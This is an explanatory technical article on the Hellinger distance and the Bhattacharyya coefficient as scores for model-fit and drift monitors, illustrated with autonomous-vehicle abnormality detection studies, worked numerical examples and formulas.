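# Hellinger distance as a test of whether a learned predictive model still fits its data

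## What a model-fit monitor does

A learned predictive model uses past data to assign probabilities to what comes next, such as a robot's next sensor reading, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or whether a patient will get worse. The world keeps changing, but the model stays the same until someone retrains it. A model-fit monitor is a separate, usually much simpler program that runs alongside the model, compares its predictions with incoming data, and raises an alarm when the two disagree too much. One way to measure the disagreement is the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap.

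*Self-Awareness In Intelligent Vehicles* (Kanapram, Marin-Plaza et al., 2020) describes such a monitor for two autonomous research vehicles. The vehicles drove four laps around a building, one behind the other, and a model learned from the recordings how steering angle and motor power normally change from one moment to the next. When the vehicles drove the route again, a pedestrian stepped out in front of the leader, which braked, waited and drove on. Braking was the right response, but the four laps contained nothing like it. The model kept predicting the motor power of an ordinary lap, the sensor readings were quite different, and the score rose sharply.

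### A prediction needs a spread

To judge whether a model fits its data, we need to know the expected spread of its errors as well as the value it predicts. Suppose the model predicts a motor power of 50 units and the sensor reads 58. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 20, meaning that a typical miss is about that size, then a miss of 8 or more happens on about 69% of readings. If the standard deviation is 2, it happens on about one reading in 16,000.

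The model has to supply a predictive distribution, the probabilities it gives to the possible next states or observations before the data arrive. The state is the true condition of the system, here the power the motor is delivering, and an observation is a sensor reading. For a quantity with a few possible values, the distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. For a continuous quantity, it is a curve with a total area of 1, and only ranges of values have nonzero probability. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a robotics textbook, uses such distributions throughout its treatment of localisation, because a robot cannot measure its own position directly and does better to track a distribution over possible positions than a single guess.

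Besides losing the spread of outcomes, a single number can hide the fact that they fall into separate groups. A vehicle that turns left at a fork half the time and right the other half has an average steering angle of straight ahead, but it never goes straight. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) shows the same problem on a toy data set with two separate bands of outcomes, where even a perfect prediction of the average falls in the empty space between them.

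The spread a model states may be a poor one. Landsgesell and colleagues use two standard terms to describe its quality. A model is calibrated if, over many predictions, outcomes behave like draws from its predictive distributions. It is sharp if those distributions are narrow. A model can be calibrated without being sharp. If it always predicts "somewhere between 0 and 1,000", it will nearly always be right, but no reading will be strong evidence against it.

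### Turning a reading into a distribution

A model-fit monitor would ideally compare the model's predictive distribution with the true distribution that generates the data, but nobody ever sees the true distribution. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives this as the reason forecasters cannot directly measure how similar a forecast is to the truth. They have only the forecast and one outcome. Hellinger distance compares two distributions, so the monitor has to build the second one from the data.

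When a sensor's errors are well understood, one reading is enough to compare possible true states by their likelihood, which is how probable the reading would be if a given state were the true one. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) describes how to compute the likelihood of each candidate state by working out what the sensor would read in that state, and then using the sensor's known noise to find the probability of the actual reading. If the power sensor has normal errors with a standard deviation of 3 and reads 58, a true power of 58 has the highest likelihood, a true power of 55 has about 61% of that value, and a true power of 50 has about 3%.

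The likelihoods are calculated for different states with the sensor reading held fixed, so they need not add up to 1 as probabilities must. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives an evidence distribution, the general name for a distribution built from what the sensors observed. In the example, it is a bell curve centred on 58, and the monitor can compare it with the model's predicted curve centred on 50.

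### From prediction to alarm

The model produces its predictive distribution before the data arrive. The monitor then compares this prediction with the evidence distribution and computes an abnormality score, which should rise when the model stops fitting. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or program acts on it.

*One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) describes most published detectors with a similar scheme and lists the Hellinger distance as one of nine popular choices for the comparison. In this scheme, a detector computes the raw distance and then normalises it, typically by working out how large the distance would get through chance alone. Without that step, a score of 0.3 means very little. Kanapram and colleagues handled this informally by setting the threshold at 0.4, because the score averaged about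 0.2 in normal driving.

The response to an alarm often gets the least attention. Kanapram, Patrone and colleagues (2020), in *Collective awareness for abnormality detection in connected autonomous vehicles*, note that a vehicle should respond by stopping or slowing down, but leave that decision out of their work. Newer robots go further. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes one system that feeds the observed next state back into the predictor before the predictor guides the robot again, and another that sorts episodes into successes, known failures and cases unlike anything in its training data. In medicine, both the monitoring and the response are often missing. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools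 registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### How a monitor goes wrong

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the process has not changed, and the false alarm rate is the share of readings (or groups of readings) from an unchanged process that raise one. A missed detection is a real change that raises no alarm. For example, a version of the vehicle monitor that tracked only position showed no significant rise during the pedestrian stop, because the vehicle had stopped on its usual path.

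Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Hinder and colleagues argue that designers can control the false alarm rate but cannot guarantee against missed detections in general, because however many readings a detector uses, some changes will be too small for it to find. They therefore advise designing around the false alarm rate.

A monitor that runs continuously can raise many false alarms even if its false alarm rate is low. At ten readings a second, a rate of 1% means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on data that did not change. With the same threshold throughout, the population stability index, a histogram-based score common in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch held 50 records, and on 1.6 days on average when it held 200. The simulation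 used one data set and five repeats, so the figure of 200 may not carry over to other data, but one should expect any score built from a histogram to depend on batch size.

Detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the first alarm. The tolerable delay depends on the use. A monitor that needs a minute of data is too slow for a model of pedestrian movement but fast enough for a model of a motor that wears out over a year.

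Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare monitors without first choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate (the share of abnormal readings that raise an alarm) against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

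Accuracy, the share of readings that the monitor classifies correctly, is a poor substitute for the AUC when abnormal readings are rare. If 98% of readings are normal, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate. When Kanapram, Patrone and colleagues simulated losing about 3% of the data packets sent by radio between the vehicles, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71, while accuracy fell only from 0.983 to 0.976. But the AUC doesn't measure delay, and it averages over many thresholds that no operator would choose.

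### What sets off the alarm

Very different events can produce the same high score. The most trivial is a single odd reading, caused by a stray reflection, a spike in a cable or a corrupted packet. The next reading fits the model again and nothing needs repair. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the usual criterion for telling noise from a real change, which is that the new pattern has to stay stable for some time.

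Drift is a lasting change in the process that produces the data. For models that predict an outcome from inputs, it matters which part of the process has changed. Suppose a model predicts motor power from speed and steering angle. If the vehicle starts to drive at speeds not seen in training, the inputs have changed, but any given speed still needs the same power as before. This is virtual drift, or covariate shift. If someone puts a heavy load on the vehicle, the same speed and steering angle now need more power. This is real drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Khan and Sadaoui's example of virtual drift is a weather model that learned from autumn data and now receives winter data. Their example of real drift is a diagnostic model facing a new strain of illness, so that the same symptoms point to a different disease.

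The distribution of the inputs and their relation to the outcome can change together. In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but the inputs seen with each outcome keep the same distribution. Dolin and colleagues mention the seasonal rise and fall of flu, which generally changes both the mix of symptoms at the clinic and the probability of flu given a cough. Terminology also varies. Hinder and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution of the data, while Dolin and colleagues use it only for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

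Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. An abrupt drift happens at one moment, as when a part breaks. In a gradual drift, old and new patterns mix until the new one takes over. An incremental drift passes through intermediate stages with no clear boundary, and a recurring drift brings back an old pattern, as the seasons do. Monitors that compare the latest data with slightly older data have trouble detecting slow drift because each step is small.

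A monitor usually can't ignore virtual drift, because learned models are rarely exactly right outside the range of their training data. If the model had the relation between speed and power exactly right, unfamiliar speeds would cause no extra errors. The monitor in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a case study in 3D printing, is meant to detect real drift, but a change in inputs alone can move its score because the model extrapolates badly. Data can also drift without making the predictions worse. Dolin and colleagues therefore want two separate tests, one for whether the data have changed and one for whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance.

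A high score shows that the model's predictions do not match the data, but not why. On an undersea cable, according to *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026), a significant deviation from the prediction points either to a mismatch in the model or to something disturbing the cable. The first calls for retraining the model, the second for sending a ship. A third possibility is a failing sensor, in which case the model and the cable are both fine.

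The evidence distribution can itself be wrong. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) separates two faults in Bayesian models, which combine a prior expectation with a likelihood. Either the prior puts its weight on states that the likelihood makes very improbable, or the likelihood is wrong and no state explains the data well. For the motor, if the manufacturer understated the power sensor's noise, the evidence distribution will be too narrow, and the score can rise even though the predictions are as good as before.

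### One reading or a window of readings

A likelihood computed from one reading gives a score immediately, which a vehicle needs when a pedestrian is ahead. But it requires a reliable estimate of the sensor's noise, and when the alarm is raised, one reading is not enough to tell a spike from the start of a lasting change.

The other way to build an evidence distribution is to collect a window of readings, say the latest 200, sort them into bins and record the share in each. This histogram doesn't require a noise figure. The monitor compares it with what the model predicts for such a window or, more commonly, with a reference histogram from a period when the model fitted well. A single spike barely changes a histogram of 200 readings, but a lasting shift changes it more as the window fills. The drawbacks are delay and the chance variation in small batches, which dominated the results for the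 50-record batches in Singh's simulation.

Some systems check both individual readings and sequences of readings. In *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025), a check on individual readings caught a short sensor spike and kept it out of the estimate of the spacecraft's orientation. That check did poorly when a sensor cut out intermittently, but a second check on a sequence of readings found the fault.

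## The Hellinger distance and the Bhattacharyya coefficient

Whether a monitor works from one reading or from a window of them, it ends up with two distributions over the same possible values: the predictive distribution P and the evidence distribution Q. The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) measures how much they overlap. For a quantity with a finite list of possible values, let pᵢ be the probability of value i under P and qᵢ its probability under Q. Multiply the two, take the square root, and add up the results over all the values:

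BC = Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

For a continuous quantity, the densities p(x) and q(x) replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum:

BC = ∫ √(p(x)q(x)) dx

If P and Q are identical, each term is pᵢ, and the terms add up to 1. If no value is possible under both P and Q, every term is 0. For any other pair, the sum is between 0 and 1, because √(pᵢqᵢ) is never larger than the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, and those averages add up to 1.

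The Hellinger distance (H) runs the other way:

H = √(1 − BC)

Many textbooks start from a different formula, which explains why H is a distance. They take the difference between the square roots of the two probabilities for each value, square it, add up, halve the total and take the square root:

H = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Expanding the square shows that the two agree. Each term (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² equals pᵢ + qᵢ − 2√(pᵢqᵢ). Over all the values, the pᵢ sum to 1, the qᵢ sum to 1, and the last part sums to −2BC. The total is 2 − 2BC, and half of it is 1 − BC. Nielsen and Boltz (2010) carry out the same steps with integrals in *The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids*.

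### Two worked examples

Suppose a model predicts that a vehicle will drive slowly 50% of the time, at medium speed 30% and fast 20%, but a window of readings shows 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Speed | Predicted p | Observed q | √(pq) | (√p − √q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.447 | 0.0056 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.0101 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.0157 |

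BC is 0.992, and both formulas give an H of 0.089.

Now suppose the model predicts (0.5, 0.5, 0), so that fast driving is impossible, and the window shows (0, 0.5, 0.5). Only medium speed contributes to the overlap, so BC is 0.5 and H is 0.707.

In the first example the slow and fast shares both differ by 0.1, but the fast share adds almost twice as much to the total. Taking square roots enlarges differences between small probabilities and shrinks differences between large ones. An observed share of 0.01 where the model predicted 0 adds about 200 times as much to the squared distance as a share of 0.51 where it predicted 0.50. A monitor based on H is therefore highly sensitive to events that the model gave almost no probability, and also to a few stray readings in a bin that should be empty.

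### Check which scale a source uses

Many authors leave out the factor of one half, so their distance ranges from 0 to √2. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) and *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2026) both do this. Gibbs and Su also note that some texts use the name "Hellinger distance" for the square of the quantity. The entry *Hellinger distance* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses H for the overlap.

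Abdi (2007), in *Distance*, uses the punctuation of French writers as an example. Full stops, commas and other marks make up 29%, 49% and 22% of Rousseau's punctuation, and 27%, 52% and 21% of Chateaubriand's. Abdi's formula has no factor of one half and gives a Hellinger distance of 0.030. Dividing by √2 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1 gives 0.021.

Thresholds need the same conversion. A threshold of 0.4 on the longer scale corresponds to an H of 0.28. Copying the 0.4 unchanged into a monitor that computes H makes the monitor much less sensitive than the original.

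### Points on a sphere

We can treat the square roots of a distribution's probabilities as the coordinates of a point. For the prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the point is (0.707, 0.548, 0.447). The squared coordinates are the probabilities, which add up to 1, so the point lies at distance 1 from the origin. Every distribution over three values therefore corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1, and every distribution over more values corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1 in more dimensions.

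The lines from the origin to the two points both have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which is BC. The angle is about 7 degrees in the first speed example and 60 degrees in the second. It never exceeds 90 degrees, because the coordinates are square roots and so are never negative. At 90 degrees the distributions have no overlap.

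The straight line through the sphere from one point to the other has length √(2 − 2BC), or √2 times H. Definitions of H that omit the factor of one half give this length. Up to the factor of √2, H is an ordinary straight-line distance, so it is symmetric and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route. For example, if a reference histogram is within 0.10 of the model's prediction and today's histogram is within 0.15 of the reference, today's histogram is at most 0.25 from the prediction.

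### The Bhattacharyya distance is a different quantity

The Bhattacharyya distance is minus the natural logarithm of BC. It is 0 for identical distributions, about 0.008 in the first speed example and 0.69 in the second. It grows without limit as the overlap approaches zero, so it can't serve as a score between 0 and 1.

The Bhattacharyya distance also violates the triangle inequality. For a sensor with two possible readings, let A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 0.5) and C = (0, 1) be distributions over those readings. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0.35 from A to B and from B to C, but infinite from A to C. H satisfies the inequality, since it is 0.54 for the first two pairs and 1 from A to C. The square of H, which some authors report, violates it, with 0.29 for the first two pairs and 1 from A to C.

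The names here can also mislead. Mielke (2025), in *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances*, uses "Bhattacharya distance" for the angle on the sphere. Theoretical statisticians call the coefficient the affinity, and quantum information theorists call it the fidelity, according to *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection* (2012).

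### What H implies about probabilities

An H of 0.089 doesn't mean that the distributions differ by 8.9%. Total variation (TV) has a more direct meaning: it is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. In the first speed example, fast driving has probability 0.2 under one distribution and 0.3 under the other, and no event has a larger gap, so TV is 0.1. BC limits TV on both sides:

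1 − BC ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²)

Both limits come from writing p − q as (√p − √q)(√p + √q). The second factor is at least as large as the first in absolute value, so (√p − √q)² is at most |p − q|. Summing over all values and halving gives the lower limit. For the upper limit, *One-Bit Distributed Mean Estimation with Unknown Variance* (2025) applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the product of the two root sums of squares. The sum of |p − q| is then at most √(2 − 2BC) × √(2 + 2BC), and half of that is √(1 − BC²).

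For the first speed example, TV must lie between 0.008 and 0.125. The range is wider in the middle of the scale. At an H of 0.4, TV could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.54. A low H guarantees that no event's probability differs by much, but a moderate H only loosely limits the largest difference.

TV also limits how well any monitor can tell two distributions apart from a single reading. Even if both distributions are known exactly, the false alarm and missed detection rates add up to at least 1 − TV, a standard result used in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026). In the speed example, this minimum is 0.9. Random guessing gives 1, so one reading is almost no help.

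### Several independent readings

Evidence builds up with more readings, at a rate that can be calculated from the BC. If the readings are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its members. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so the sum over all possible sequences factors into a product of sums, one per reading. Each of these sums is the BC for a single reading, so the BC for n independent readings from the same distribution is the single-reading BC raised to the power n.

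| Independent readings | BC | H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.924 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.455 | 0.738 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.990 |

In the first speed example, the two error rates of the best possible test add up to at least 0.62 with ten readings and at most 0.02 with 500. The Bhattacharyya distance is convenient for this kind of calculation because the distance for 500 readings is 500 times the distance for one.

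The same rule applies to independent quantities measured at the same moment. If a machine has 50 independent sensors and each has a small mismatch, with a BC of 0.99, the mismatch for all of them together is large, with a BC of 0.61 and an H of 0.63.

The rule can badly overstate the evidence when successive sensor readings are not independent. This is often the case, since a motor's power now is close to its power a tenth of a second ago. The rule also applies to the probabilities of whole sequences, and the distance between two histograms does not grow this way. If the true shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the histogram of a long window stays about 0.089 from the prediction, and lengthening the window only reduces the chance variation around that figure.

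### Changing units and merging bins

Applying the same reversible conversion to both distributions, such as changing Celsius to Fahrenheit or replacing every power reading with its logarithm, does not change H. Where a conversion stretches the scale, it lowers p, q and therefore √(pq) by the same factor. The range of values widens by that factor, so the integral of √(pq) stays the same.

If the conversion is not reversible, H can fall but never rise. Mielke proves both statements. Sorting readings into bins is irreversible because nobody can recover the exact reading from the bin. In the first speed example, suppose the monitor records only "medium" and "not medium". The predicted and observed shares both become 0.3 and 0.7, so H drops from 0.089 to 0 and this histogram can't show the change that is still in the data.

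### Two normal distributions

If P is normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and Q is normal with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, the integral has an exact solution:

BC = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The square root is the spread factor, which depends only on the ratio of the standard deviations. It is 1 when they are equal, 0.89 when one is twice the other, and 0.45 when one is ten times the other. The exponential is the mean factor. It is 1 when the means are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the combined spread of the two curves.

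Suppose a model predicts a motor's power as 50 units with a standard deviation of 2, and the evidence distribution has mean 58 and standard deviation 3. The spread factor is 0.96 and the mean factor is 0.29, so BC is 0.28 and H is 0.85. Nearly all of the mismatch comes from the means. If the model's standard deviation is 20 instead, a reading of 58 is ordinary and the mean factor rises to 0.96. But the spread factor drops to 0.54, so H is still 0.69. Even with a reading of exactly 50, H would be 0.68. H stays high because one distribution is much wider than the other, which is not what an operator means by a bad prediction. This matters a great deal when a filter computes such a score at every reading.

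When the state has several components with correlated errors, such as steering angle and motor power, covariance matrices replace the variances. *Cumulant-free closed-form formulas for some common (dis)similarities between densities* (2020) gives the result:

BC = |Σ₁|^¼ |Σ₂|^¼ |Σ|^−½ × exp(−⅛ dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two covariance matrices, Σ is their average, d is the difference between the means, and the vertical bars mean the determinant. Misprints of this formula are easy to find, so anyone who codes it should test it. In the exponent, Mielke's version inverts the covariance matrices before adding them instead of after. A summary table in Nielsen and Boltz lacks a square root in the spread term, though the formula in their text is right. Two tests catch both errors. Two identical normal distributions must give a BC of 1, whatever their spread, and two with a standard deviation of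 1 and means 1 apart must give 0.882.

BC also has a short formula for Poisson distributions, the usual model for the number of independent events in a fixed time. It is exp(−½(√a − √b)²), where a and b are the two average counts. If a model's average is 100 card payments an hour and the true average is 121, the square roots are 10 and 11, so BC is 0.61 and H is 0.63.

### Where the measure came from

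The German mathematician Ernst Hellinger introduced integrals of this type in his 1907 dissertation and a longer 1909 thesis, while working on operator theory, a branch of pure mathematics. Mielke traces the distance in its present form to a 1948 paper by Shizuo Kakutani on infinite products of probability distributions. Kakutani credited John von Neumann with pointing out the connection to Hellinger's work. The name "Hellinger distance" has been standard since the early 1960s.

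Anil Kumar Bhattacharyya, a statistician at the Indian Statistical Institute, arrived at the coefficient in a series of papers in the 1940s while looking for a practical measure of how far apart two populations are. Bhattacharya (1946), *On a measure of divergence between two multinomial populations* (the spelling of his name varies), treats populations whose members fall into a fixed set of categories, as readings fall into the bins of a histogram.

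Settimi, Smith and Gargoum (1999), in *Approximate Learning in Complex Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, used H to bound approximation error rather than for monitoring. Their dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked uncertain quantities that change over time, predicted how radioactive material would spread through the air after a nuclear accident. Exact updating was too slow, so they replaced the exact distributions with normal approximations after each observation. Using the link between H and TV, they showed that the approximations together could shift any forecast probability by at most 0.01.

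Settimi and colleagues compared two distributions that came from the same model and data, so a small H meant only that the shortcut was accurate, not that the model fitted the world. The bound could become large when the observations conflicted with the model, but Settimi and colleagues relied on separate diagnostics to catch that.

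## Scoring each reading against a predicted state

Settimi and colleagues measured H between two distributions from the same model. Carlo Regazzoni, Lucio Marcenaro and their colleagues at the University of Genoa have used H to compare a model with its sensor readings. Each time a reading arrives, their monitor computes H between the state the model predicted and the states the reading supports. Divya Kanapram was the lead author on most of the vehicle studies, including the pedestrian test.

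The model is a dynamic Bayesian network with three levels. The bottom level holds the sensor readings, which are noisy measurements of the vehicle's true state in the middle level. The top level is a label for the current pattern of driving, and each label has its own simple rule for how the state changes. An algorithm assigns the labels as numbers, though some correspond to patterns a driver would recognise, such as a steady left turn.

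### Learning normal driving

Kanapram and colleagues recorded the training laps using each vehicle's lidar (a laser range scanner), stereo camera, and encoders for quantities such as steering angle, rotor velocity and motor power. They synchronised the vehicles' clocks over a network, sorted the readings by time, and rescaled every quantity to between 0 and 1. They then learned a separate model for each pair of quantities, such as steering angle and motor power.

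The method next adds a rate of change to every state. To get the rates, it runs a filter over the recording that always predicts no change, then divides the filter's errors by the time step. If power goes from 50 to 51 units in a quarter of a second, the error is 1 unit, so the rate is 4 units per second. The method also allows for accelerations and higher derivatives, but the vehicle models use only the first derivative.

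The growing neural gas algorithm then sorts the data into clusters of similar values. It adds clusters as it runs, so nobody has to fix their number in advance. The method runs it once on the states and once on the rates, and stores each cluster's mean and covariance. A state cluster paired with a rate cluster makes a combined state, such as "wheels straight, medium power, power rising". In the pedestrian test, Kanapram and colleagues obtained 35 clusters of each kind and kept 442 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

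The last thing to learn from the laps is a transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from one combined state to another. With 442 combined states, the matrix has 195,364 entries. The four training laps contained only about 3,200 readings, or about seven per combined state, so more than 98% of the entries have no observation behind them. This may be enough data for a vehicle that repeats the same lap, but it gives little basis for deciding whether an unfamiliar change is abnormal or just didn't occur in those four laps.

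Each combined state also has a linear motion model:

next value = current value + u × Δt + noise

Here u is the average rate in the cluster and Δt is the time between readings. Each model is linear, and switching among many of them approximates nonlinear behaviour. *Learning Multi-Modal Self-Awareness Models for Autonomous Vehicles from Human Driving* (Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues, 2018) gives the matrices to use in code. The later vehicle papers put u × Δt in the row for the rate, so the predicted value never changes.

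### Two filters working together

A Kalman filter tracks a quantity by alternating between prediction and correction, using normal distributions throughout. The prediction step moves the current estimate forward with the motion model and widens it, because the motion model is imperfect. The correction step moves the estimate part of the way towards the new reading, by an amount that depends on how precise the prediction and the sensor are.

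In the earlier example, the model predicts a power of 50 units with a standard deviation of 2, and the sensor reads 58 with a standard deviation of 3. The 8-unit gap between them is the innovation. The variances are 4 and 9, so the filter moves the estimate 4/(4 + 9), or 31%, of the way from the prediction to the reading. The corrected estimate is 52.5 with a standard deviation of 1.7.

A single Kalman filter has one motion model, and the vehicle has hundreds. A particle filter deals with this by keeping many guesses, called particles, about which combined state the vehicle is in. The group's Markov jump particle filter gives every particle its own Kalman filter. For each new reading, it does the following:

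1. Each particle draws its next combined state at random, using the transition matrix.
2. The particle's Kalman filter predicts the next value with the motion model of that combined state.
3. The reading arrives, and the Kalman filter corrects its estimate.
4. The particle gains weight if the corrected estimate fits its combined state, and loses weight if not.
5. The filter draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so good guesses multiply and bad ones die out.

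The number of particles grows with the number of motion models, so a model with more of them takes longer to run. In a longer paper on the same vehicles, Kanapram and colleagues report that training the model for one pair of quantities took about 14 seconds and processing a reading took 0.025 seconds, which is fast enough for 40 readings a second.

### The formula for the score

The score compares the prediction from step 2 with the reading, before any correction:

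BC = ∫ √( p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) × p(zₖ | xₖ) ) dxₖ

Here xₖ is the state at reading k, and zₖ is the reading. The first density is the predictive distribution and the second is the likelihood. H is then calculated from BC as usual, and is 0.85 for the numbers above.

The likelihood is a density over readings, so it integrates to 1 over z, but the integral in the formula runs over x. H stays between 0 and 1 only if the likelihood also integrates to 1 over x. This happens automatically when a sensor reports the state directly with normal noise added, and the likelihood is then a bell curve centered on the reading.

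Comparing the raw likelihood with the predicted state distribution fails when the sensor uses a different scale from the state. If the reading is half the state plus noise, the likelihood integrates to 2 over the state, and a perfect match has a Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) of 1.41. The Hellinger distance, H = √(1 − BC), is then undefined because 1 − BC is negative. If the reading is four times the state plus noise, the likelihood integrates to a quarter, so BC never exceeds 0.5 and H never falls below about 0.71, however good the model is. Both problems disappear if the likelihood is first rescaled to integrate to 1, which turns it into the evidence distribution, before taking the square root.

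Rescaling doesn't work for the rate of change. A power sensor doesn't measure how fast power is rising, so a single reading is equally probable for every rate, and the likelihood has an infinite area in that direction. The monitor can leave the rate out of the comparison or treat the difference between two successive readings as a measurement of the rate. Krayani's 2022 thesis from the same group, *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios*, includes these differences among the observations and treats the evidence from a reading as a normal distribution centred on that reading. The vehicle papers write the integral over the full state, including the rate, but leave this step implicit.

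### From distance to overlap

The group's 2018 score was simpler. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had a person drive the vehicle, learned a model of its positions, and measured the distance between each new position and the Kalman filter's predicted mean. Each particle makes its own prediction, so they took the median distance over all particles. This score is in the units of the data and has no upper limit. As written, the formula uses only the reading and the predicted mean, so a miss of 8 units counts the same whether the predicted standard deviation is 2 or 20.

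H appeared in work that the group presented in 2019. Kanapram, Campo and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Bayesian Approach for decision-making in Ego-Things*, list it as one of four novelties, along with growing neural gas for the clustering, data from the vehicle's controls, and a procedure for choosing among sensors. (The 2018 work clustered with a self-organising map, which requires the user to fix the number of clusters.) Because of these other changes and a new test, the results can't show how much H contributed. The formula for H also lacks a rule for combining the particles, so anyone reproducing the work has to supply one.

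### Which sensors caught which events

In the pedestrian test, the monitors that used steering with power and velocity with power detected the leader's stop at the threshold of 0.4. The monitors that used steering with velocity and position data did not detect it. The follower's peak for steering with power was lower than the leader's because the follower slowed down gradually before stopping behind the leader.

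In the 2019 work by Kanapram and colleagues, a vehicle met an obstacle, made a U-turn, and drove the route in the opposite direction. They labelled each stretch of the drive as normal or abnormal by hand and computed the AUC. They later tested an event in which a vehicle swerved around a pedestrian standing in its path.

| Model learned from | Pedestrian stop | Swerve | U-turn (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
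| Steering and power | caught | caught | 0.78 |
| Velocity and power | caught | missed | 0.64 |
| Steering and velocity | missed | caught | 0.77 |
| Position | missed | caught | not tested |

Only the combination of steering and power did reasonably well on all three. Most of the pattern makes sense, because braking changes power but barely changes steering, and a swerve does the reverse.

It is harder to explain why the H monitor for steering and velocity missed the emergency stop. Kanapram and colleagues attribute the miss to the steering angle, which hardly changes in an emergency stop, but the velocity drops to zero. In *Graph-Powered Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Abnormality Detection in Ego-Things Network*, Thekke Kanapram, Marcenaro and colleagues (2022) detected stops by the same vehicles from velocity alone, using a different score. So the velocity data contained the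 information needed to detect a stop, but the H monitor for that pair did not pick it up.

For position data, Kanapram and colleagues took a rise in H to about 0.2 as a sign that the vehicle had left its usual path. That is half their threshold, and it equals the average they give for normal driving. The same value of H evidently means different things for different pairs of sensors, so one threshold probably can't work for all of them.

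Adding sensors didn't always improve detection. In the U-turn test, steering, velocity and power together reached an AUC of 0.73, less than steering with power. Power alone was the worst, at 0.60. The best AUC, 0.78, is somewhat optimistic because it was picked from seven sensor sets scored on the same test drive. Choosing the sensors also requires labelled examples of abnormal driving, but the monitor is meant to catch events that nobody has seen before, and the best sensors for a stop were not the best for a swerve.

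The labels can distort the comparison too. In *Incremental Learning of Abnormalities in Autonomous Systems*, Zaal, Iqbal and colleagues used the same H score on a small Lego robot with wheel encoders, sonar and an overhead camera. When the robot approached an obstacle, the sonar score rose before the robot began to swerve, because the sonar had already detected the obstacle. This early alarm would be the most useful one on a real vehicle, but the camera ranked best and the sonar did poorly, which Zaal and colleagues attributed partly to noise and partly to the early detection.

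Monitoring each vehicle separately can also miss anomalies in how the vehicles move together. In another test, the pedestrian stopped only the follower, and the leader drove on. The leader's model of its own driving correctly showed nothing unusual. To catch such cases, Kanapram and colleagues recorded how often each cluster of leader positions occurred together with each cluster of follower positions. Their score was 1 minus the probability of the pair and did not use Hellinger distance. It rose during the follower's stop. They describe this part as preliminary.

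### Lost messages and the accuracy figure

Each vehicle also runs a model of the other, which it can check only against data received by radio. Kanapram and colleagues simulated the radio link in conditions ranging from open country, where most of the signal travels straight to the receiver, to a built-up area, where only reflections reach it. The table shows the results for the follower's monitor of the leader during the pedestrian stop, at the higher of the two data rates they report.

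| Direct signal relative to reflections | Packets lost | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss (ideal link) | 0% | 0.904 | 0.983 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.865 | 0.980 |
| 2.6 | 0.7% | 0.841 | 0.978 |
| 1.8 | 1.6% | 0.774 | 0.976 |
| 0 | 4.1% | 0.699 | 0.976 |

A lap has about 800 readings, so the entire drop in accuracy comes to about five more mistakes.

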